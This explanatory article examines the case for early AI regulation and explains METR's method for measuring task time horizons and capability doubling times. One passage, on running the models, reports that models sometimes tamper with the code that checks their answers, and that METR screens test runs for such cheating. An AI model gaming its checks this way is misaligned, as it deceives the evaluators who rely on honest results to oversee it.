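# Acting early on AI regulation because progress is exponential: the argument and the evidence on capability doubling times

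## What is the argument for making AI rules before the technology passes a threshold?

The case for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) early often rests on how fast the technology improves. Laws take years to write, pass and bring into force. If the abilities of AI systems double every few months, a legislature that waits until those systems are visibly dangerous will finish its law long after the danger arrives. On this view, governments should start making rules while AI still looks harmless.

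Proponents most often cite a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, and most recently found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Other evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The figures concern frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, where new abilities appear first and new dangers would too.

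### Exponential growth and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every six months reaches 4 after one year, 16 after two, 64 after three and 1,024 after five. After two and a half years it is at 32, about 3% of its five-year value, and half of the rise comes in the last six months.

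Written out, a quantity that starts at N₀ and has a doubling time d stands after a time t at

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

and it reaches some higher level N* after

t* = d × log₂(N*/N₀).

If a quantity grows at a rate r per period, its doubling time is d = ln 2 / ln(1 + r), so one that grows by 26% a day doubles every three days.

The waiting time t* depends on the logarithm of the level N*, but it is proportional to d. Suppose two experts disagree by a factor of ten about how long a task a model must be able to complete before it is dangerous. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so at METR's latest pace their waiting times differ by one year. If they disagree about whether the doubling time is four months or eight, one expert's waiting time for any given level is twice the other's.

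On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve looks nearly flat for most of its length and then rises steeply. Analysts therefore usually draw it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper, and a change in the doubling time bends it. Fox's explainer for policymakers, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises them to watch the slope of the line more than the latest point on it. If the trend holds, it matters little whether the best model can handle tasks of 12 hours or 16, since the gap is less than half a doubling.

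### The premises

Proponents word the argument in different ways, but most of them rely on something like this:

1. The capability of frontier models grows exponentially, with a doubling time of months.
2. At some level of capability, a capability threshold, a model poses a new and grave kind of risk.
3. Rules take years. The policy lag, the time from the decision to make a rule until the rule takes effect, is many doubling times long.
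4. Harm done beyond the threshold is hard to undo.
5. So governments must start making rules while models are still well below the threshold and look harmless.

The claim that AI capability has grown exponentially can be tested against data. The argument also depends on that growth continuing, which measurements of past models cannot settle.

How long policy lags behind technology is also an empirical question, and the American record strongly supports the premise that it does lag. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the free-market R Street Institute, traces the difficulty of passing a broad AI law to the disputes that had sunk comprehensive privacy bills, including how far federal law should override state law and who should be liable. Senator Marsha Blackburn went further, saying that Congress had proved that it "cannot legislate on emerging technology", in a remark quoted in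 the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*. If she is right, the lag has no fixed length, and starting early does not guarantee that rules will be ready in time.

Whether a dangerous threshold exists is partly a question of fact and partly a judgement. A tester can check whether a model finds exploitable flaws in a bank's software, but how much of that ability is too much depends on the bank's defences and on how much risk a society will accept. In METR's data, the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles repeatedly, but nobody has shown that danger rises in step with it.

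The argument for acting early is much stronger for rules against irreversible harms than for AI regulation in general. Deaths are final, and nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that hold its abilities) once thieves have copied them. But a later law can still stop a wave of fraud or a badly designed product.

The argument also assumes, usually without saying so, that starting too early does less harm than starting too late. An early rule may miss its target or slow down something useful. The pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) acknowledges this more openly than most in *My simple argument for AI policy action*, granting that policy "is much more of a machete than a scalpel". TFD's argument doesn't depend on a doubling time. TFD argues that powerful AI will probably arrive within 20 years, that there is a reasonable chance it will do serious harm without safeguards,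 and that reducing that chance is worth some loss of speed. Starting early helps because it takes time to learn about a technology's effects, and because habits become harder to change. TFD's example is social media, which parents now find very hard to limit because nearly every teenager has a phone.

Exponential growth means lawmakers have to start while the evidence of danger is still thin. Suppose the quantity in the earlier example, which climbs from 1 to 1,024 in five years, reaches the threshold at 1,024, and that a law takes two years. Lawmakers then have to begin at the end of year three. With a doubling every six months, the quantity is only at 64 by then, or 6% of the threshold. If it had grown by equal amounts each year, it would be at about 615, or 60%, and the problem would be plain to anyone who looked. Much of the argument's force therefore comes from the claim that people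 will look at the 6% and see no urgency.

### How Amodei and Brundage put it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made this mismatch of speeds the theme of his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in four years, models went from barely managing a sensible line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. More than a decade of evidence supports scaling laws, the consistent patterns in how models improve as developers use more computing power. Amodei expects the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if these laws hold for another year or two, and Congress can easily take longer than that to pass a law.

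Anthropic believed much of this in 2023 but did not ask for binding safety rules, and Amodei gives two reasons. First, people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like the latest consumer app, and few policymakers could be persuaded to go beyond a hands-off approach. Second, Anthropic thought future models might help someone build biological weapons or might act on their own in harmful ways, but it did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then was likely to require a lot of pointless compliance work and miss the main dangers. Amodei says the company had seen this happen with its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments. With a rigid list, requirements that hardly matter can take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks are left out. A company can rewrite its own policy much more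 easily than legislators can rewrite a statute.

Anthropic settled on transparency rules, which would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. Lawmakers could later use that information to write narrower and better laws. The company supported SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York in 2025, and SB 315 in Illinois early in 2026.

Amodei wants stronger rules now because the danger has become more concrete. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and Amodei believes biological risks may soon follow. The essay calls for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe models, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay. Amodei welcomes what governments have begun to do but worries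 that it is "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

This is a weaker position than the numbered argument. Followed strictly, that argument would have had binding rules in preparation well before Mythos Preview existed. Amodei spent the early years on gathering information and kept the binding rules until the risk was visible, and if policy is now a year late, part of that year is the price of the choice. Nor does the essay disown the choice. It foresees AI that resembles weaponizable nuclear material more than aeroplanes, and says that rules for such systems should wait while governments lay the groundwork. (Amodei also runs one of the companies that the rules would bind, and has a commercial interest in how they turn out.)

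Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, called for faster action. On the day in December 2024 when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, he wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI better than humans in nearly every cognitive domain was almost certain to arrive within a few years, and that decisions "made in the next few months" would shape how governments handled it. He cited the first acts of the Trump administration and the new Congress, a planned British AI bill, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He thought the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation and far more technical expertise in government by the end of 2025 at the latest. He admitted that he had no airtight argument for any of this.

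The timing was poor. Earlier that month, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024), Senate Republicans had abandoned more than a year of work on AI legislation. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to run safety tests and share the results with the government before release, according to the blog post *They Asked for Regulation. Here's How It's Going*. *US states pass AI laws despite federal pushback* (2026) describes two later attempts to block state AI laws: a proposed ten-year moratorium, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, and an order Trump signed in December 2025 to challenge such laws in court. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this with the mood of 2023, when OpenAI itself was asking for licences for powerful models.

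Brundage's deadline passed without a comprehensive federal law. The direction of federal proposals changed again during 2026. In June, a bipartisan House draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). By September, Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block models, again overriding state law (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to stop dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

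Brundage was right that the first months of 2025 would matter, since the revocation removed the only federal testing requirement. But two years later the large decisions are still open, and Congress has stronger proposals before it than it had then. A proponent of early rules can answer that models became dangerous during exactly those two years, and that on Amodei's account politicians grew more willing to act once they could see the danger. Proponents would expect that sort of delay, but so would someone who thinks legislators should wait for evidence, and that person would be less troubled by it.

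### The comparison with epidemics

People often explain why others underrate AI by comparing it to the early weeks of Covid-19. The entrepreneur Shumer (2026) opens *Something big is happening in AI* with "Think back to February 2020" and says AI is in the phase when the warnings still sound overblown. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, had drawn the same parallel in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he complained that politicians and journalists failed to take the pandemic seriously long after its scale was clear from the trend. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* calculates that something that doubles twice a year grows a million-fold in a decade.

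Britain's response to Covid-19 shows the harm that acting late can do when growth is exponential. The government advised distancing on 16 March 2020 and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and cited modelling that estimated this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. That is 48% of the deaths in the first wave, according to Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*, a summary by barristers who represent bereaved families. The inquiry also found that if the government had brought in restrictions sooner, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. This finding bears more closely on AI, because it answers the objection that early regulation must be heavy-handed by showing that early measures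 can be milder.

For half a century, psychologists have studied people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend a growing series by intuition. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it. People seem to grasp that the series multiplies, but they use too small a multiplier. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) gives a model of those results in which people typically take in less than a fifth of the true exponent. For the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, where each number is about 2.7 times the last, that means multiplying by roughly 1.2. Five steps later the series has passed 22,000, while a person who reasons this way expects about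 400. More data points did not help, but *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found the error considerably smaller when the numbers went down.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, argues that a seminal study in this literature is seriously flawed and that researchers still cite it. But the basic finding does not depend on a single experiment. Two teams found the bias again in March 2020, during a real epidemic.

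Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 students at Swiss universities about a country with 974 infections. They described the same growth in two ways and asked about it in two ways, randomly assigning each student to one of the four combinations.

| Growth described as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated the growth |
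|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | How many cases in 30 days? | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | How many cases in 30 days? | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | How long until 1 million cases? | 30 days | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | How long until 1 million cases? | 30 days | 30 days | 21% |

Students made the largest errors when they were given a growth rate and asked for a quantity. Their errors were much smaller when they were given a doubling time and asked when the count would reach a given level. The argument for early AI rules usually takes the second form, so misjudging exponential growth is a poor explanation for why an official who has seen METR's chart does nothing. Such an official may doubt that the trend will continue, or that it will lead to anything terrible. However, results from students may not apply to officials, and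 many officials have never seen the chart.

The other team, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), linked the error to political views in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. They asked Americans to guess the number of cases on each of the past five days. The average guesses lay close to a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 46%. In a second study, some participants first read three sentences explaining that cases were doubling every three days. In a third, some worked out their forecast in three-day steps, and their final estimates were 173% higher than those of a control group. Both ways of helping people understand the growth also raised support for social distancing by a statistically significant amount.

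The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* applies the idea to AI and calls underrating its progress "exponential blindness". But the experiments only partly support this. Schonger and Sele told their students that the growth was exponential, and the students still miscalculated it. In AI, people disagree about whether the growth is exponential and how long it will stay so, and someone who expects it to level off is not making an arithmetic mistake. Schonger and Sele's later paper, *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), notes that most or all of the usual examples eventually reach a limit, so an S-shaped curve may describe the long run better.

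The epidemic comparison has other weaknesses. Infections are well understood to spread exponentially because each infected person infects others, until too few are left to infect. The AI trend is a line through past data, and it depends on companies continuing to spend money and find new methods. Infection counts also roughly measure how many people are harmed, which benchmark scores do not. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that Covid spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI reaches the world through markets, procurement cycles, liability rules and slow-moving organisations. This is a good objection to predictions that offices will empty within months, but it is weaker against the dangers that worry Amodei, because an attacker using a model to find software flaws doesn't have to wait for a procurement cycle.

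For lawmakers, the most important difference between Covid and AI is whether a remedy was known. In March 2020 British ministers had clear advice to impose a measure that everyone expected to work, and the inquiry blames them for adopting it late. In 2023, according to Amodei, even the people most worried about AI could not have said which tests a law should require.

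## How is the length of task an AI can complete measured?

A doubling time requires a quantity that can keep doubling, but scores on most AI tests cannot exceed 100%. Models are also taking less and less time to saturate tests, that is, to solve so much of a test that it no longer measures their ability. Comparing models released years apart is even harder, because questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 could attempt in 2019 are trivial for current models, and GPT-2 would have scored zero on anything that challenges them.

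METR therefore measures ability in human working time, which has no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed with a stated probability. The 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which that probability is 50% and 80%. Kwa and colleagues credit the idea of rating AI by human time to the researcher Richard Ngo, who in 2023 described a "1-month AGI" as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do the same job.

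### The tasks

METR's first suite, TH1, contained 170 tasks from three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Time a person needs | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a programmer's day, such as choosing the right file or completing a word of code |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning |
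| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Open-ended engineering problems from machine-learning research |

One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person three seconds, is to choose which of the files run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md is a shell script (a list of commands for the operating system). Programmers recognize it by the ending .sh. A medium task takes 56 minutes. The solver receives data in one format and examples of the same kind of data in another, and has to work out the conversion rules and write a Python program that applies them. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past trades. The solver has to make it about 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips, while keeping all its functions.

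METR added the very short SWAA tasks so that it could measure old models. GPT-3 answered 65% of them correctly but solved none of the HCAST tasks. METR wrote the SWAA questions without testing them on any model, to avoid favouring one.

Every task is self-contained. The instructions run from a sentence to a few paragraphs, the solver can do everything by typing text, and a program scores the result. At least one person has completed each task. METR keeps most of the tasks secret because developers could spoil the test by training their models on them. About 15% are public, according to an analysis of modelling assumptions that METR (2026) published in March.

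A long task also has to be a single piece of work. The FAQ for METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current measurements, treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

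These requirements allow objective scoring, but they also make the tasks tidier than the work in most jobs. None of the tasks involves negotiating with a colleague, and in most of them a single mistake does not have serious consequences.

The suite has grown as models have improved. METR (2026) introduced TH1.1 in January, with 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results from a third suite, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 includes tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

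### Timing people

A task's length is the measured time skilled people take to complete it, called its human baseline. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. They work in the same computing environment as the models and generally get the same instructions. METR records their screens and voices to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. For the original suite of tasks, it used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

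When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. The ordinary average is two and a half hours. A few very slow attempts would dominate an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean better predicts which tasks models will solve. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that ordinary averages would be about 25% longer.

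METR ignores failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues explain that using the failures would have required enough attempts at each task to estimate how the chance of success rises with time spent, which was impractical. They add that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models. Some lacked particular expertise or seemed to get bored, and the pay scheme encouraged people to abandon a hard task for an easier one. These failures reveal little about how hard a task is for a machine, but leaving them out probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are, and so understates what models can do.

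METR sets the length of some tasks differently. Its researchers had to estimate the time for 21 of the HCAST tasks. On RE-Bench, each person had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR rates all of these tasks at eight hours. To succeed, a model must match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR employees did the SWAA questions in a purpose-built web app because the usual set-up adds at least a few seconds to every timing, a large error for a task that takes two seconds.

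### Running the models

A language model only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. This lets the model write code, run it and see what went wrong. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold using a small separate set of tasks, then runs the model on the full suite. The same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task. METR now uses six runs, each with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark meant to represent human performance.

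METR then checks the records of the runs for cheating. A model may score well without doing the work, for example by tampering with the code that checks its answer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human readers to find suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide what to do about each one.

These decisions can change the result a lot. According to gentic.news, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a 50% horizon of about 5.7 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and about 13 hours when it counted cheating as success. The difference is more than one doubling, or about four months of progress at METR's latest pace. METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. That is the right choice for measuring skill, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

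### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for each task and a record of the model's successes and failures. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

- p is the probability that the model completes the task.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the model's 50% horizon, in the same units as t.
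- β is the steepness of the curve: the larger it is, the faster success falls off as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

METR knows t and the outcomes, and uses logistic regression, a standard statistical procedure, to find the best-fitting h and β. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon (t = h), the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. The formula uses logarithms, so only ratios of times matter. Going from one hour to two reduces the model's odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

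METR groups similar tasks into families, such as crosswords of different sizes. A model that can do one task in a family can often do the rest, so METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 puzzles therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The formula adapts item response theory, a set of methods for analysing exams. Statisticians usually estimate how hard an exam question is from who got it right, but METR uses the time a task takes people as its difficulty. The horizon is therefore measured in minutes and hours, and one model's horizon does not depend on which other models took the test. This works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. They generally are. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. However, the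 relation is not equally strong at all task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI.

### A worked example: GPT-5

When METR first measured OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread). These two numbers determine the whole curve.

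A success probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. For the logistic function, the expression in brackets equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so at 25 minutes

β(log₂ 137 − log₂ 25) = ln 4.

The two logarithms differ by about 2.45, since 137 minutes is 2.45 doublings of 25 minutes. Dividing ln 4 (about 1.39) by 2.45 gives β ≈ 0.56.

An eight-hour task takes 480 minutes, which is 1.81 doublings above GPT-5's 50% horizon. The expression in brackets is then −0.56 × 1.81, or about −1.01, and σ(−1.01) is about 0.27, so GPT-5 should complete roughly 27% of such tasks.

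| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 27% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. GPT-5 should fail a third of the tasks that take a person an hour and succeed at 27% of those that take a full working day. Whether it can do a day's work therefore depends on how often it has to succeed. This matters for a law with a capability threshold, because different dangers call for different levels of reliability. A criminal who can try many times and easily see what worked may be satisfied with 27%, but even 80% would be too low for a company that lets a model run its payroll unsupervised.

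The formula can also give the horizon for any other success probability q:

h(q) = h × 2^(−ln(q/(1−q))/β)

For a success rate of q = 99%, the natural logarithm of the odds is about 4.6, and dividing that by 0.56 gives 8.2 doublings. Halving 137 minutes 8.2 times leaves about 30 seconds. By this calculation, GPT-5 can do a task with 99% reliability only if a person could do it in that time or less.

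METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because it has far too little data at that end of the curve. GPT-5's implied 99% horizon falls in the gap between SWAA, whose longest tasks take 30 seconds, and HCAST, most of whose tasks take more than four minutes. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths. Simple probability gives a similar number, because a model has to complete about 300 tasks in a row without a failure before a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

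METR reads the 80% horizon off the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so the two are not fully independent. If a new model does better on very long tasks and the same on short ones, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not become worse at anything. METR calls the 80% figure something of an afterthought, added to check whether the choice of 50% affected the trend. The choice had little effect in the original data, where the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but the doubling times differed by three days. If β, the slope of the curve, is about the same for every model, the 80% horizon is about the same fraction of the 50% horizon each time, so the two double at about the same rate.

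### From horizons to a doubling time

To find the trend, METR plots the horizon of each frontier model against the date on which its developer announced it, and fits a straight line to the logarithms:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × (release date)

Here a sets the height of the line, and b is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/b. The first paper used 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. The line rose by about 1.76 doublings a year, or one every 207 days.

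METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It randomly samples task families, then tasks within them, then runs, allowing repeats, and redoes the calculation. The spread of results over 10,000 repetitions shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks and runs were in the data. For a single model, the spread can be very wide. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With so much uncertainty, a 10% or 20% lead over the previous model means little.

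The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon, because many errors affect all models alike. If the hired professionals took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that plausible errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed doubling times by less than 10%. METR's method is therefore more reliable as evidence for early rules, since that argument depends mainly on the doubling time, than for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a legal threshold set in hours.

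### Common misreadings

The time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, though many readers assume it is how long an AI can work by itself. The gentic.news article, for example, describes METR's test as a measure of how long a model can operate before its performance degrades or a person has to step in. According to METR's page, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. Kwa and colleagues also calculated that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have earned for the same work.

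METR reads a model's time horizon off a fitted curve, and models succeed at tasks both shorter and longer than that figure. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes and completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. The horizon is therefore not the length of the longest task a model can do, although the research group Epoch AI's web page *METR Time Horizons* describes it as "the longest task that the model can complete".

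The 50% is an average over tasks of a given length, and much of the variation is between tasks, so it doesn't mean the model has an even chance at each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Because a model fails some tasks every time, retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent. With independent attempts, a model with a 27% chance of success would have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries.

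The tasks used to measure horizons come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a horizon of eight hours does not mean that AI can do everyone's job for a day. Horizons vary widely between fields. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at only about two minutes. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that AI can take over, because the horizon measures the length of tasks, not the share of jobs AI can do.

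The human in the comparison is a skilled person who has never seen the project before, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, as METR suggests. Kwa and colleagues tested how much familiarity with the code matters, using a handful of real problems from METR's own code. The people who maintained the code solved them 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors METR hired for its timings. One problem took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The gap should be smaller on METR's usual tasks, which require little background knowledge.

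The models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than they fitted the maintainers' times. One problem required only simple comments in ten files. The maintainers did it in under five minutes, while a contractor took more than an hour and a half. The three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, failed in all 30 attempts. The contractors often did not know the project's tools, whereas the models knew them but struggled to keep track of how the whole project fitted together.

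## What doubling times has METR found since 2019?

METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) fitted one line to frontier models from GPT-2 onwards in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of their paper on the method. The best of these models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. The researchers suspected that progress had sped up in 2024 but had little evidence for it. When they left out the very short SWAA tasks, the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate since 2019. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one month of human work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

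METR has changed its tasks twice since then, and every fit to recent models has given a shorter doubling time than the first one.

| Published | Suite and number of tasks | Models fitted | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | TH1, 170 | from 2019 | about 7 months | – |
| January 2026 | TH1, 170 | from 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 162–223 days |
| January 2026 | TH1, 170 | from 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 129–211 days |
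| January 2026 | TH1, 170 | from 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) | – |
| January 2026 | TH1.1, 228 | from 2019, with TH1 results for models before 2023 | 196 days (6.4 months) | – |
| January 2026 | TH1.1, 228 | from 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107–161 days |
| January 2026 | TH1.1, 228 | from 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | – |
| November 2026 | TH2 | recent frontier models | 3.6 months (110 days) | 2.1–4.9 months |

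The January figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the second suite and compared it with the first.

### How new tasks changed the trend

To revise TH1 into TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, altered 53 and left 102 unchanged. The new tasks came from the HCAST set and had passed METR's quality checks too late for the original paper. Most of the removed or altered tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat.

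METR remeasured only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a lot of work to run in the new set-up. The TH1.1 trend from 2019 therefore reuses the old results for those three models, so its close match with the TH1 trend is unsurprising. The two suites can only be compared properly from 2023 onwards, where the doubling time is 165 days under TH1 and 131 under TH1.1. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means 26% more doublings a year, 2.8 instead of 2.2.

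The cause is visible in the results for single models:

| Model | 50% horizon on TH1 (minutes) | 50% horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

TH1.1 lowered the horizon estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, so the trend line became steeper. OpenAI released GPT-5 about 29 months after the first GPT-4. On TH1, GPT-5's horizon is 26 times as long as GPT-4's, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. On TH1.1 it is 61 times as long, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 4.9 months. The doubling time changed because the new tasks affected weak and strong models differently. An error that stretched every horizon equally would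 not have changed it.

METR also moved to new software for running its tests, but found that this accounted for little or none of the change in horizons. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's went from 56 to 57. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

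The new doubling time of 131 days lies just inside the old confidence interval, which began at 129. This is only slightly reassuring, because METR calculates these intervals as if it had drawn a completely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs. A partial revision was enough to move the result almost to the edge of the range. METR considers TH1.1 the better suite, and it probably is, since it has fewer broken tasks and more long ones. But the doubling time for "software tasks" depends on which tasks METR chooses, so there is no single true value that a larger sample would reveal.

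### When the models outgrew the tasks

TH1.1 was useful for only a short time. METR said when releasing it that it had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours, nearly three times that of Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of a statistical fit that keeps the curve from taking extreme shapes. Two days later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the time horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours. The correction changed the estimate by about a quarter of a doubling, or one month of progress at METR's latest pace. That change is tiny compared with the 95% confidence interval, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

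Intervals become this wide when a suite has few tasks that the model fails, because METR needs plenty of failures to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. TH1.1 had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and according to Cotra, who works at METR, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The few it never solved largely determined where the curve crossed 50%. METR had also timed people on only five of the suite's 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

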